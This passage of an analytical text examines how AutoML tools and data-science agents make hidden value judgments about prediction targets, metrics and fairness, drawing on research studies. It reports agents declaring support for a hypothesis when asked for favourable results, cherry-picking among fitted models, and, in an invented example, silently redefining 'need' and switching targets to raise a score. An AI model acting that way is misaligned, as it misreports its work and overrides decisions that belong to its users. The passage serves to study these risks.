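4. Average the five losses.
5. Pick the next candidate. Some tools do this at random. Others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a small model to the results so far and uses it to guess which untried settings will do well.
6. When the time runs out, return the candidate with the lowest average loss, or a blend of several good ones.

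The target variable is a column of the dataset $D$, and the metric determines the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The search varies only the algorithm $A$ and its hyperparameters $\lambda$, so it can't improve the target or the metric. Letting it vary the target too would make the choice of target worse, because it would select a column that contains "no" for every patient, which can be predicted with zero loss.

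The makers of a tool decide what goes into $\mathcal{A}$, and Weerts and colleagues point out that this choice also has consequences. A tool that offers only simple, readable models is easier to audit. But a simple model may not fit both of two groups whose illnesses follow different patterns, and the user never sees the models that the makers left out.

### A run on census records

AutoGluon, a free AutoML library developed at Amazon, has a published tutorial that uses the Adult census file to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the May 2025 version, written for release 1.3.1, the user loads 500 records and names one column, "class", as the target. The library makes the following choices in about ten seconds:

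- It finds two different values in the column and infers a yes-or-no task.
- It treats income above $50,000 as the positive class. The log notes that it selected this "arbitrarily".
- It selects accuracy as the metric.
- It sets aside a random 20% of the records, 100 people, for validation.
- It prepares the data, including any missing values. The tutorial advises users not to fill gaps themselves.
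- It keeps all 14 features, including race, sex and native country.
- It trains 13 models from a fixed list, then looks for the best blend of them.
- It leaves the decision threshold at 0.5.

On 9,769 other records, the result has an accuracy of 0.840, a precision of 0.704 and a recall of 0.561. These three figures are enough to work out how many people the model gets wrong. With unrounded values, the total number of errors is $(1-0.8398) \times 9{,}769 = 1{,}565$. For each high earner in the file, the model misses $1-0.5608 = 0.4392$ of a person on average. It also raises $0.5608 \times 0.2962/0.7038 = 0.2360$ false alarms, because 29.62% of the people it flags are not high earners. That makes 0.6752 errors per high earner, so the file must contain $1{,}565/0.6752 \approx 2{,}318$ high earners. The remaining numbers follow:

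| | Predicted above $50,000 | Predicted $50,000 or less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns above $50,000 | 1,300 | 1,018 | 2,318 |
| Earns $50,000 or less | 547 | 6,904 | 7,451 |
| All | 1,847 | 7,922 | 9,769 |

The model misses 44% of the high earners, which may not matter to a shop deciding whom to send a catalogue. If the positive class were an emergency admission, the same table would mean that 1,018 people heading for hospital get no call from a nurse. The tool selected accuracy, which counts each of those misses as no worse than an unnecessary phone call. If a miss is four times as bad, the weighted total of errors is $547 + 4 \times 1{,}018 = 4{,}619$, and misses account for 88% of it. The cost-based threshold from the previous section would address this, but only someone who knows how bad each kind of error is can supply the weights.

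AutoGluon has since reached release 1.6.3, and its developers reran the tutorial on 31 October 2026 with a development build of the next version. The AutoGluon defaults described above are the same, except that the library now trains 11 models instead of 13. The newer run used 1,000 training records, and its accuracy was 0.853, its precision 0.752 and its recall 0.567. By the same arithmetic, the model found 1,314 high earners, missed 1,004 and raised 434 false alarms. The gain in accuracy over the 2025 run came mostly from having 113 fewer false alarms, as the model missed only 14 fewer high earners.

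The arbitrary choice of positive class doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect precision and recall. According to the documentation for AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor*, the library sorts the two labels and treats the second as positive. This works well for 0 and 1. But if a hospital labels its patients "admitted" and "not admitted", the positive class would be "not admitted". Recall would then measure the share of non-admitted patients the model correctly identifies, and a manager who asked the tool to maximise recall in order to find admissions would have it optimise for the wrong class. In the 2025 census run, swapping the classes would raise the reported recall from 56% to 93% without changing any predictions.

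The library also estimates how much each feature matters by shuffling that column among the test records and measuring how far accuracy falls. In the 2025 run, shuffling race made no difference, shuffling sex lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and shuffling marital status lowered it by 5.6 points. These results don't show that the model ignores sex, because marital status is a proxy for it in this file. They do suggest that the team could drop race and sex with almost no loss of accuracy. Users can exclude any column by listing it in an option, but the tool doesn't prompt them to do so.

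One of the 14 features, "fnlwgt", is a survey weight rather than a fact about the person. It is roughly the number of people in the population whom the record represents. AutoGluon has a separate option for such weights, but the tutorial doesn't use it, so the library treats the weight as another possible predictor of income.

The tool also chose its final model on little evidence. In the 2025 run, three models tied for first place, each with 85 of the 100 validation records correct, and the blend gave all its weight to one of them. A random forest that got 84 validation records right did best on the test records, with 30 more correct predictions than the chosen model. The tool picked one of these nearly equal models (see the previous section) without checking which people would have received different predictions from the others.

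Other defaults would matter more in a hospital than in the census file. If the target has more than two categories, such as the reason for a patient's next admission, AutoGluon excludes from training any category with fewer than 10 examples and never predicts it. A random validation split can also make the model look more accurate than it is when each patient has several rows, because the same person may appear in both the training and validation data. The notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* describe an option that keeps a patient's rows together or always validates on later dates, but the user has to turn it on.

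### Default metrics in other tools

The default metric depends on which product the team uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers AutoGluon's table-based models in its SageMaker service with a different default for yes-or-no tasks, according to its documentation. Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics* lists the defaults for a rival product.

| Type of target | AutoGluon | AutoGluon in SageMaker | Red Hat |
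|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy |
| Several categories | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| A number | Root mean squared error | Root mean squared error | $R^2$ |

The last row contains less disagreement than it seems to, because $R^2$ and mean squared error rank models in the same order. On a given set of validation records, $R^2$ equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. Both metrics square the errors, so choosing either one involves the same value judgment, that being wrong by $100,000 about one patient's spending matters as much as being wrong by $10,000 about each of a hundred patients. The search will therefore favour models that get the most expensive patients right.

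The first row, the metric used to compare models, matters more. Given the same patients, the same library compares models by how many patients they classify correctly when it runs on a laptop, and by how well they rank all the patients when it runs in SageMaker. Neither metric suits a programme with places for only the highest-ranked 2%. AutoGluon's built-in metrics don't include precision among the highest-ranked people, and none of them compares errors between groups. Users can write their own metric, and all three products let them replace the default by writing a few words of code or choosing from a menu. But a user who doesn't know that choosing a metric means making a decision about patients has no reason to look for that option.

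Some tools also infer the type of task. According to AWS's *Autopilot datasets and problem types*, the user can specify whether the target is a number or a category, or let the software detect it from the data. Suppose the extra-care team's target is the number of emergency admissions, which ranges from 0 to 6. If a tool treats these values as categories, predicting 5 for a patient who has 6 admissions is as big an error as predicting 0.

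### Tools that create the target

AutoML starts from a finished target column, but a hospital's database contains separate, dated events such as visits, bills and test results. Turning these into a target is called prediction engineering. *A Survey of Open Source Automation Tools for Data Science Predictions* (2022) describes its two parts: a labelling function that computes the target from a slice of the records, and a procedure that applies this function to each case at the right times.

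*Machine learning 2.0* (2018) adds two settings, the prediction window and the lead. The prediction window is the period when the software looks for the outcome, and the lead is the gap between making the prediction and the start of that window. Suppose the extra-care team sets a cutoff of 31 December 2024, a lead of one month and a window of twelve months. The software builds each patient's features from records up to the cutoff. Then it applies the labelling function, which in this case counts emergency admissions, to the period from February 2025 to January 2026. It can repeat this with earlier cutoffs to get more training examples.

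*Cardea* (2020) applies the method to electronic health records. A model that predicts readmission usually has its cutoff when the patient leaves hospital, and one that predicts length of stay has it when the patient arrives. Fixing the cutoff prevents most leaks caused by using later information.

These tools automate the bookkeeping but leave the definition of need to a person. *Machine learning 2.0* assigns the labelling function to a subject matter expert. A useful side effect is that the definition becomes a short function with named settings, which a nurse or manager can ask someone to explain. In a hand-built pipeline, it may be spread over several scripts.

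Other systems propose the targets too. *MLFriend* (2019) recommends prediction tasks built from templates. *Prediction Factory* (2018) criticizes the usual practice of fixing the prediction problem before anyone knows how accurately a model could solve it. It proposes generating many problems, solving them automatically and letting data scientists write reports on the results, in order to select problems with a good business case.

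A few templates can generate many prediction targets. *OpenRFM* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model for databases of linked tables, lists eight ways to summarise an entity's future events, including whether any occur, how many, their sum and the time until the next one. Applied to three kinds of hospital event over four time windows, these would yield up to 96 targets. OpenRFM also creates tasks by hiding a value in an existing row for the model to fill in, which comes close to treating every column as a target. These tasks are used to train the general model before anyone applies it to a particular problem, so they don't determine which column is worth predicting.

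If the extra-care team chose among 96 targets by how accurately each could be predicted, it would probably pick one that is regular and well recorded, such as the number of repeat prescriptions. Patients who rarely see a doctor would rank low on that target. But the software also makes it easy to compare who would get a place under each target, as recommended earlier.

### How practitioners use AutoML

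People who use AutoML tools seldom automate the whole job. *Whither AutoML?* (2021) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had used AutoML in real applications, all of whom did part of the work manually. They gave the tool hints, added safeguards around its output and reshaped their data into a form it could handle. The paper concludes that complete automation is neither realistic nor desirable.

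Other research from the period has similar findings. *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of AutoML in companies, cites interviews with 20 data scientists who valued the tools as an aid to their intuition but not as a replacement for it. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools* (2022) reviews similar work, including a recommendation that users be able to customise tools to their preferences. It also reports a finding that good performance doesn't guarantee a tool's success, because people also need it to be easy to use and its results to be interpretable.

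This is evidence that practitioners intervene, but much weaker evidence that they intervene in choices that involve value judgments. They may override a tool because a model is too slow or a prediction looks odd. Reshaping the data is the most relevant habit, because a team doing it might reduce a range of outcomes to yes or no, or delete incomplete rows. People can make these choices to suit the tool without noticing who is affected.

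Research on AutoML also tends to start after the hardest choice, what to predict, has been made. For *Trust in AutoML* (2020), researchers asked four graduate students to build models from the Titanic passenger list, spending 30 minutes with each of four commercial products, from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O. The products needed no code and automated everything from data preparation to evaluation. The passenger list is a standard practice dataset whose target, survival, is already chosen.

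Weerts and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion even when other information contradicts it. They cite an earlier finding that practitioners may accept the output of model-explanation tools without investigating further. A user might similarly assume that an AutoML system has found the right objective as well as the best model. Automation can also leave a team with less understanding of its data, because people often discover problems in the data while building models by hand.

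### Adding a fairness metric to the search

If a search can maximise accuracy, it can also take account of a gap between groups. There are two main ways to do this. A constrained search minimises error among models whose gap stays below a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{A,\lambda}\ \text{error}(A_\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(A_\lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

A multi-objective search sets no limit on either measure and returns the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose the extra-care team's search finds five models, each with its own error and gap in recall between town and village patients (the figures are invented).

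| Model | Error | Recall gap | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.0% | 30 points | Yes |
| B | 11.4% | 12 points | Yes |
| C | 11.9% | 14 points | No, B is better on both |
| D | 12.0% | 7 points | Yes |
| E | 14.5% | 2 points | Yes |

With the gap limited to 10 points, the constrained search returns D. The managers never learn that B has a slightly larger gap and a lower error, or that E nearly closes the gap but has a much higher error. With the multi-objective search, they see all four models on the front and have to choose among them.

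Weerts and colleagues see advantages both in constraining the search and in computing the whole Pareto front. A constraint makes the search simpler and its result easier to communicate, but it changes the goal to finding the best model that meets the limit. They think the whole front is more useful while people are still deciding what they want. If the limit changes later, the team can pick another model from the front, whereas a constrained search might have to start again. They also warn against borrowing limits from the law. Researchers often cite the "four-fifths rule", but it applies to a narrow area of US labour law, and turning it into a metric takes several questionable steps.

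Experiments have given encouraging results when fairness is defined by a metric. Tuning the hyperparameters of standard algorithms under a fairness constraint worked as well as using algorithms designed for fairness, and sometimes better. Another study improved fairness metrics but slightly reduced predictive performance. In face recognition, a search over network designs and settings found better combinations of fairness and performance than existing methods for reducing bias. This kind of search works with many kinds of model and usually with any fairness metric the user supplies. It also saves time that a team could use to choose better data or a better target.

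Newer systems try to involve people more. *HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) lets data scientists and domain experts write rules for the search. A rule can require or forbid a processing step, or fix the order of steps. Users also name the groups to compare, including combinations such as Black women. The software searches within these rules and proposes new ones based on the results. When two rules conflict, it applies neither and leaves the decision to a person.

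The researchers tested the system on the Adult, German credit and COMPAS datasets, giving each search an hour. They measured success by hypervolume, the area that the Pareto front covers when performance and fairness both run from 0 to 1. A single model with a performance of 0.7 and a fairness ratio of 0.8 covers $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Adding a second model with a performance of 0.6 and a fairness ratio of 0.95 raises the total to $0.56 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.65$.

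On each of the two fairness metrics tested, at least one version of the system matched or beat a search without rules. All versions performed about equally on the German credit data. On the other two datasets, combining rules written in advance with rules found during the search worked best, and the prewritten rules helped most in the first ten minutes. The system also produced specific warnings, for example that certain pipelines for the credit data discriminated against divorced or separated men.

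These results show that good rules can speed up a search, but not that consulting people makes a model fairer, because the initial rules came partly from earlier research and every new rule that passed a fixed cut-off was accepted automatically. Hypervolume also measures how good a range of options is, while a hospital has to use one of them.

### Why fairness cannot be automated

Weerts and colleagues support fairness-aware AutoML, but conclude that "fairness cannot be automated". One reason is that a search can satisfy a metric in ways nobody wanted. It can equalise false positive rates by raising the better-off group's rate, which helps no one. In the previous section's example, a search could close the recall gap between villages and town by finding only 17 or 18 of the 34 village cases instead of 28. An employer could select men and women for interview at equal rates by inviting the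 least qualified women, few of whom would get past the interview.

Another reason is that most fairness metrics treat the recorded outcome as correct. A model that predicts high spending could satisfy equalized odds perfectly and still give too few places to Black patients, as in the Obermeyer study, and the search would not detect the shortfall.

People also have to decide which groups to compare, and results are hardest to measure accurately for the smallest groups. If the team compares many small groups and reports the largest difference, that figure tends to exaggerate the disparity, because some differences will look large by chance.

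Published tests of these systems give little guidance on such problems. Weerts and colleagues list nine papers on fairness-aware AutoML, each using one to four datasets. Seven used the Adult census file, where no real decision about anyone depends on the prediction. Weerts and colleagues say they cannot endorse using the existing benchmarks to claim progress in fairness research.

Better tools could reduce some of these limits. The same researchers want tools that warn about very small groups or large differences in base rates, and that deliberately slow users down at important choices. Such a warning would have been useful in the census tutorial, where the only notice about an arbitrary choice concerns the positive class. But someone would still have to decide what the model is for. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a town that could use machine learning to catch fraud in welfare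 applications, or to find people who qualify for welfare but have never applied. An AutoML search could optimise a model for either purpose.

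## Which choices data-science agents make

AutoML needs somebody to name a target column before it can start, but a data-science agent can start from a vague one-sentence request. Its language model can interpret the request, look through a database and write the code to build the column. This makes agents useful to managers who can't program, but it also allows software to determine who counts as needing care, which AutoML leaves to the user.

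### From a request to a finished model

An agent works in a loop. The language model writes a piece of code, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next piece. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that most recent systems also search over several candidate solutions instead of developing only one.

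Suppose a manager gives an agent access to the hospital's records and types "find patients who need help". The run below is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

| Step | What the agent does | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Takes "need help" to mean "likely to become very expensive" | The construct |
| Inspect the data | Finds bills, admissions, prescriptions and blood tests, and notes that only the bills have no gaps | Nothing yet |
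| Plan | Defines the target as being among the top 10% of spenders next year | Target variable, time horizon and cut-off |
| Write code | Drops patients who have less than a year of records or no HbA1c result, and keeps all the other columns | Exclusions and features |
| Run it | Trains three types of model, after fixing an error in a date column | Which models compete |
| Read the score | Gets an AUC of 0.81 | The metric |
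| Revise | Adds last year's spending as a feature, gets 0.86 and stops | The final model |

The manager receives a ranked list of names and a message that the model has an AUC of 0.86. The HbA1c rule removes 15,000 patients, including 6,000 of the 10,000 villagers. If the agent scores patients with the same code, none of those 15,000 can get a place. The manager could find this out by reading the code, but a manager who needed an agent for this work might not be able to do that easily.

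An agent can change the target as well as the model as it repeats the loop. Suppose it had first tried to predict emergency admissions and got an AUC of 0.70. Switching to spending would raise the AUC to 0.86, but that would not show that the list had improved. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas followed also switched to a target that suited its data. An agent can do this in minutes, before anyone has a chance to object.

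### What the user gets to confirm

A coding agent can stop and ask for permission, but the permissions concern what it does on the computer, not how it analyses patients' data. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings used for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one experiment. The agent could edit files, run scripts and create folders without manual approval, but it could not access the web or files that hold passwords and keys. No setting covered decisions about the analysis, so the agent could, without approval, run a script that drops thousands of people from the data.

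The research system FairAgent (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents more of the value judgments to the user. The agent examines an uploaded dataset and recommends a target variable, a list of protected attributes, a fairness metric and a method for reducing the gap between groups. The user can accept or replace each recommendation, and also sets a limit for the gap. The software then adjusts the model until the gap is close to that limit.

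This is better than making the choice without telling the user, because the user at least sees that there is something to decide. But Dai and colleagues built the system for people without deep technical expertise, who have little basis for rejecting a recommendation. Weerts and colleagues feared automation bias in AutoML, and it seems at least as likely here.

Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent with five language models on the Adult census data and on records of American law students. They limited the gap between groups to 0.05, measured by either demographic parity or equalized odds, and every result fell between 0.04 and 0.06. Accuracy was less predictable. In one set-up that enforced demographic parity on the law school data, accuracy was about 90% with four of the language models but 72.5% with the fifth. The gap was almost the same for all five, so a user who picked the fifth would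 have got much less accurate predictions that were no fairer.

These tests show that FairAgent can meet a limit on a given metric, but not whether it recommends a metric that suits the decision or how often users overrule it. The two datasets also make the choice of target easy, since researchers have used each for years to predict the same outcome.

### What MLE-bench measures

MLE-bench, the best-known test of these agents, starts after somebody has made most of the choices in the table above. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a stated problem. Each competition supplies a task description, the data, the metric and the format for the predictions. Jin and colleagues explain that the benchmark splits each competition's original training data into a new training set and a hidden test set. It then compares the agent's score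 with those of the human competitors and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the score is high enough.

Agents have improved quickly at this. In late 2024 the best system won medals in 17% of the competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0%) when its agent had 48 hours for each task, and in 70.7% with the standard 24 hours, which equalled the previous best. Both figures come from a single run per task. The 48-hour agent also beat the median human competitor on 84% of the tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly over concern that some systems draw on solutions to the same or closely related competitions.

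Jin and colleagues give an example of the choices made before a Kaggle competition starts. The task was to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given forum rule. The organisers supplied 2,029 labelled comments, so somebody had already decided which ones broke the rules. The metric was the AUC within each rule, averaged over the rules, so a rule with few comments counted as much as a rule with many. That weighting is a value judgment about whose complaints matter.

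An agent that worked on this task still had to make skilled decisions. It used the number of web links in a comment as a feature. It also noticed that the test would include unfamiliar rules, so it checked its model by leaving out one rule at a time. These decisions were all meant to improve its score on the metric that the organisers had chosen.

Chen and colleagues write the usual goal of such agents as

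$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} h(m)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains every program the agent could write and $h$ is the metric, measured on validation data. An AutoML tool searches a list of algorithms that its makers drew up, so an agent has far more freedom in $\mathcal{M}$. It has no freedom in $h$. Chen and colleagues' own agent keeps a list of "problems" and runs an experiment on each proposed solution, but a problem here is something that holds down the score, such as a shortage of memory. The agent keeps a solution only if it raises $h$ by a set amount.

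Their system also calculates $h$ outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't tamper with it. In the extra-care run, by contrast, the agent writes the scoring code and decides what it measures.

A medal rate of 76% is strong evidence that agents can solve prediction problems that people have already defined, but it doesn't show how well agents define problems themselves. To test that, researchers would need vague requests with several defensible targets, and judges who know the work. The judges might give an agent credit for asking whether "need" meant illness or avoidable admissions, which a leaderboard that ranks everyone on one number can't do.

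### Targets proposed by a language model

In *RT-J*, Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) built a general-purpose model that fills in a missing value in a database after seeing at most a few hundred examples. They needed thousands of realistic prediction tasks to train it, so they collected 639 databases from the web and asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to propose what to predict in them.

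For each database, the language model received a summary of the tables, basic statistics and a few sample rows. It proposed each task by filling in one of 25 templates, such as "will this total exceed a threshold in the next period?" or "how many days until the next event?". For instance, given New York City's records of residents' complaints, it proposed predicting the average number of hours each city agency would take to resolve a complaint.

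Software then checked each proposal against fixed rules. It confirmed that the columns existed, that the tables linked properly and that any column the task averaged or summed contained numbers. It also rejected thresholds that would put nearly every case on the same side. The researchers then trained a simple decision-tree model on each task and removed tasks that were almost trivial or whose data changed too much over time. They kept some that the simple model couldn't solve, since a stronger one might. This left 6,023 tasks.

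Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that these checks show a task is valid for its database but not that it is meaningful, so they reviewed the task descriptions and code by hand. Many tasks matched real decisions, such as reviewing an account's credit limit based on its predicted highest balance. About 100 tasks used columns with no clear meaning, including a ratio of "feature1" to "feature0".

Neither the checks nor this review covers who would gain or lose if someone acted on the prediction. The complaints task passes every check, but a city that rewarded agencies for short resolution times might favour those that close complaints without fixing anything. Residents who never complain also don't appear in the data.

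The researchers told the language model to set thresholds near the median of the column, which gives a predictive model plenty of examples on both sides. In the extra-care programme, this technically convenient threshold would define about 25,000 of the 50,000 patients as high-need, although there are only 1,000 places. The labels would not distinguish the sickest patients from the others in the top half.

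This does little harm in RT-J, where the tasks are used only to train a general model, but the same procedure would be a poor way to choose a prediction target for a hospital.

### How much agents' analyses vary

The most detailed evidence about agents' discretion comes from experiments in which agents test scientific hypotheses. Human researchers often disagree when they do this. In a well-known project, 29 teams used the same data to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't.

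In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with agents, using the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate but left the rest of the analysis open. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an audit by another language model, which read each run's full transcript and rejected those with invented results or serious errors of method.

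The approved analyses still disagreed. The agents used the voter survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political ideology more closely. Some approved runs estimated a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents had made different decisions about how many variables to control for, which type of regression to use and whether to combine elections from different years.

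Three groups of researchers also varied the wording of the request, with different results.

| Experiment | How the agents worked | Effect of stating a belief | Effect of asking for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Free analysis of a fixed quantity | Modest | 34 to 66 percentage points more support than with a sceptical wording |
| Miao and colleagues | Fitted 100 models in ten rounds, saw the results, then reported one | Moved estimates towards the belief | Not tested |
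| Alizadeh and colleagues | Wrote a plan before running any analysis, then followed it | Changed methods but not average estimates | Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 90% of runs, and Codex's from 15% to 25% |

The experiment in the middle row comes from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). For one of their four questions, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, the researchers gave some agents a short statement of a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration view. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Agents with opposite views reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, 72% of the gap between human teams with opposite views. A gap of 0.008 remained when the researchers scrambled the immigration figures, which left no real effect to find.

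Because Miao and colleagues had recorded every model, they could see how the beliefs affected the results. Both sides got almost the same estimates in the first round, but a gap grew as the agents decided what to try next. After similar negative results, an agent with the anti-immigration view treated them as evidence, while one with the pro-immigration view attributed them to differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. The pro-immigration agents also used the yearly flow of immigrants more, which tended to give positive results, and the total number of immigrants less, which tended to give negative ones. Finally, each agent picked one of its 100 models to report, which widened the gap further.

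Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same question but found no such effect. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each with neutral instructions and 20 times each with a statement that the agent believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents used somewhat different methods when given the statement, but their average estimates hardly changed.

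The most likely explanation is that Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write their plan before they saw any results and were told not to tune their results. Miao and colleagues' agents had ten chances to react to what they found, and began to diverge only after the first. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the models in a run, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one the agent reported. There may be other causes, including the different language models. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent's beliefs matter less if it has to commit to a plan in advance.

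A written plan did not protect the conclusions, however. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates changed little, but it declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. In most of these runs, the agent had left out of its plan any rule for what would count as support, rather than openly lowering its standards. It declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule, compared with 2 of 9 such runs under neutral instructions.

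### Why reading the report is not enough

Miao and colleagues also asked whether reviewers would notice anything wrong. A language model reviewed all 160 final reports and passed 137 of them (86%), with similar pass rates for reports from both sides. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then assessed a sample of 40, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Three reviewers read each report, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of the 40 (78%).

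The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 78% is therefore a rough figure. It suggests that an expert who reads a summary of the final model will often accept it, but it doesn't prove that the analyses were sound. The summary covered the outcome, the sample, the control variables and the method. It left out the 99 models that the agent had tried and not reported, so a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had picked the most convenient one.

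Repeating an agent's analysis gives better evidence than reading one report closely. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. For each dataset, they ran Codex 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version shuffled to remove all relationships. They also made small changes that shouldn't alter the answer, such as renaming the columns. They considered a "yes" well supported if the average score was clearly above 50 and the scores on real data overlapped little with those on shuffled data.

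Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one of these tests, although a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11. The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data, because it either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Another agent's estimates of how often a repeat of the analysis would give a higher score were only loosely related to what happened.

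### Agents compared with human analysts

Human analysts also vary, and by some measures they vary more. Rewolinski and colleagues asked three data scientists to score the 29 human reports on red cards on the same 0-to-100 scale. By these scores, 76% of the human reports amounted to a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's. Scores for the agent's reports clustered around 70 and 40, while scores for the human reports were spread more evenly.

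In the immigration study, Codex's methods were about as diverse as those of 20 human teams, and Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many models per run as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But Alizadeh and colleagues listed 174 decisions an analyst could make, and found 32 that human teams made but neither agent ever did. Six of the 32 were decisions to include particular Eastern European countries. The instructions asked for a focus on advanced welfare states, which may explain some of these omissions. The researchers identified the agents' decisions by searching their code and output automatically, so the counts are approximate.

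Both agents dropped incomplete rows in every model they fitted, which is directly relevant to the extra-care programme. The human teams dropped them in 91% of theirs.

### What carries over to prediction

A hospital can check its predictions of which patients will fall ill by waiting a year to see who was admitted, but nobody can look up the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. An agent that tries 100 sets of features and keeps the one that scored best, partly by luck, will lose much of its advantage on new records. If people have fixed the target, the records and the metric, an agent also has little room to choose a model that suits a belief, because a different model will usually score better. Predictive models should therefore vary less in accuracy than these analyses varied in their conclusions.

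That protection doesn't cover choices that a test score can't compare. Miao and colleagues trained a model to predict from a description of an analysis's methods whether it would find a positive or a negative effect of immigration. The model predicted this well, with an AUC of 0.92. The two most informative choices were which measure of support for welfare the agent used and which countries it included. In a predictive project, these correspond to choosing the target variable and choosing whose records to use, and accuracy is a poor guide to both.

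Naming a target column does not ensure that agents reach the same result. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, but their agents' results still differed because the agents prepared the data differently and included different variables. A more detailed specification seems to reduce these differences. When the researchers gave agents the documented methods of one human team from the football project, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

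The evidence on beliefs is harder to apply, because these experiments' results conflict on how much a belief matters on its own, and none of them tested the kind of request in which managers often reveal one. For example, one manager might ask for "patients who keep misusing the emergency department" and another for "patients we have failed to reach". An agent could reasonably choose the number of emergency visits as the target for the first and missed appointments for the second, and the two lists might have few names in common.

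An explicit request for a favourable conclusion is a clearer danger. In the earlier example of town and village patients, precision differed by 4 percentage points between the groups and recall by 31. An agent told to show that the model is fair could report only precision, and a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find no error. In the immigration study, Claude Code's conclusions changed similarly while its estimates barely changed.

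Shared habits could also matter more in prediction than in research. If one scientist drops incomplete records, another may fill the gaps and reach a different answer. But if hundreds of hospitals used the same agent and it dropped incomplete records, they would all exclude the same kind of patient.

The exact rates in these studies will soon be out of date because stronger models have appeared. Better models may make fewer statistical mistakes, such as finding relationships in shuffled data. It is less clear that they would agree more about which target to predict, because the data don't determine that choice.

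### Who settles each choice

The table below covers the choices from the earlier sections. The AutoML column is for a tool like AutoGluon when the user specifies only a target column. The agent column is for an agent asked to "find patients who need help". Both columns show the usual case, and users can make any of these choices themselves by giving more instructions. Agents also use standard software libraries, whose defaults apply unless the agent's code overrides them.

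| Choice | AutoML | Data-science agent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, such as need or likely benefit | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
| Target variable | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
| Time horizon | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
| Cut-off that turns a quantity into yes or no | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
| Weights in a combined target | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
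| Which patients and years to include | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent |
| Whether to merge or drop small groups | Left to the user, except that a default drops rare target categories | Chosen by the agent |
| Treatment of missing values | Set by a default | Chosen by the agent |
| Which features to use | Set by a default: keep them all | Chosen by the agent |
| Whether to use protected attributes and proxy features | Set by a default: keep them | Chosen by the agent |
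| Metric | Set by a default | Chosen by the agent |
| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Set by a default: equal | Set by a default: equal, unless the agent adds weights |
| Decision threshold | Set by a default: 0.5 | Set by a default: 0.5, unless the agent ranks patients or picks another |
| Which groups to compare, and by which fairness metric | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent, which may compare none |
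| How much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap | Left to the user | Chosen by the agent, or left to the user in FairAgent |
| Which of several nearly equal models to keep | Chosen by search | Chosen by search |

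## Settling the value judgments before the tool runs

An agent that gets a one-sentence request will decide for itself what counts as need. Having a person choose the target variable may not solve the problem, because a person using fast modelling software can go wrong in much the same way.

### How quick feedback affects the choice of target

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 students to choose targets for a predictive model. All had taken at least one machine-learning course or tutorial, and 33 had applied machine learning to a real problem. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to identify students with mental health problems, so that the university could offer them therapy. The other was to identify students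 whose academic performance was falling, so that they could get tutoring.

For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no survey answers that could serve as the target. The answers for mental health ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand washing. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets (10 single answers and 45 pairs). Software quickly trained a simple model on any target they picked and reported the model's sensitivity (also called recall). In the earlier notation, participants chose the rule $g$, but sensitivity measured only the model $f$.

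The researchers compared four interfaces:

- No ranking: participants put together targets and tested them one at a time.
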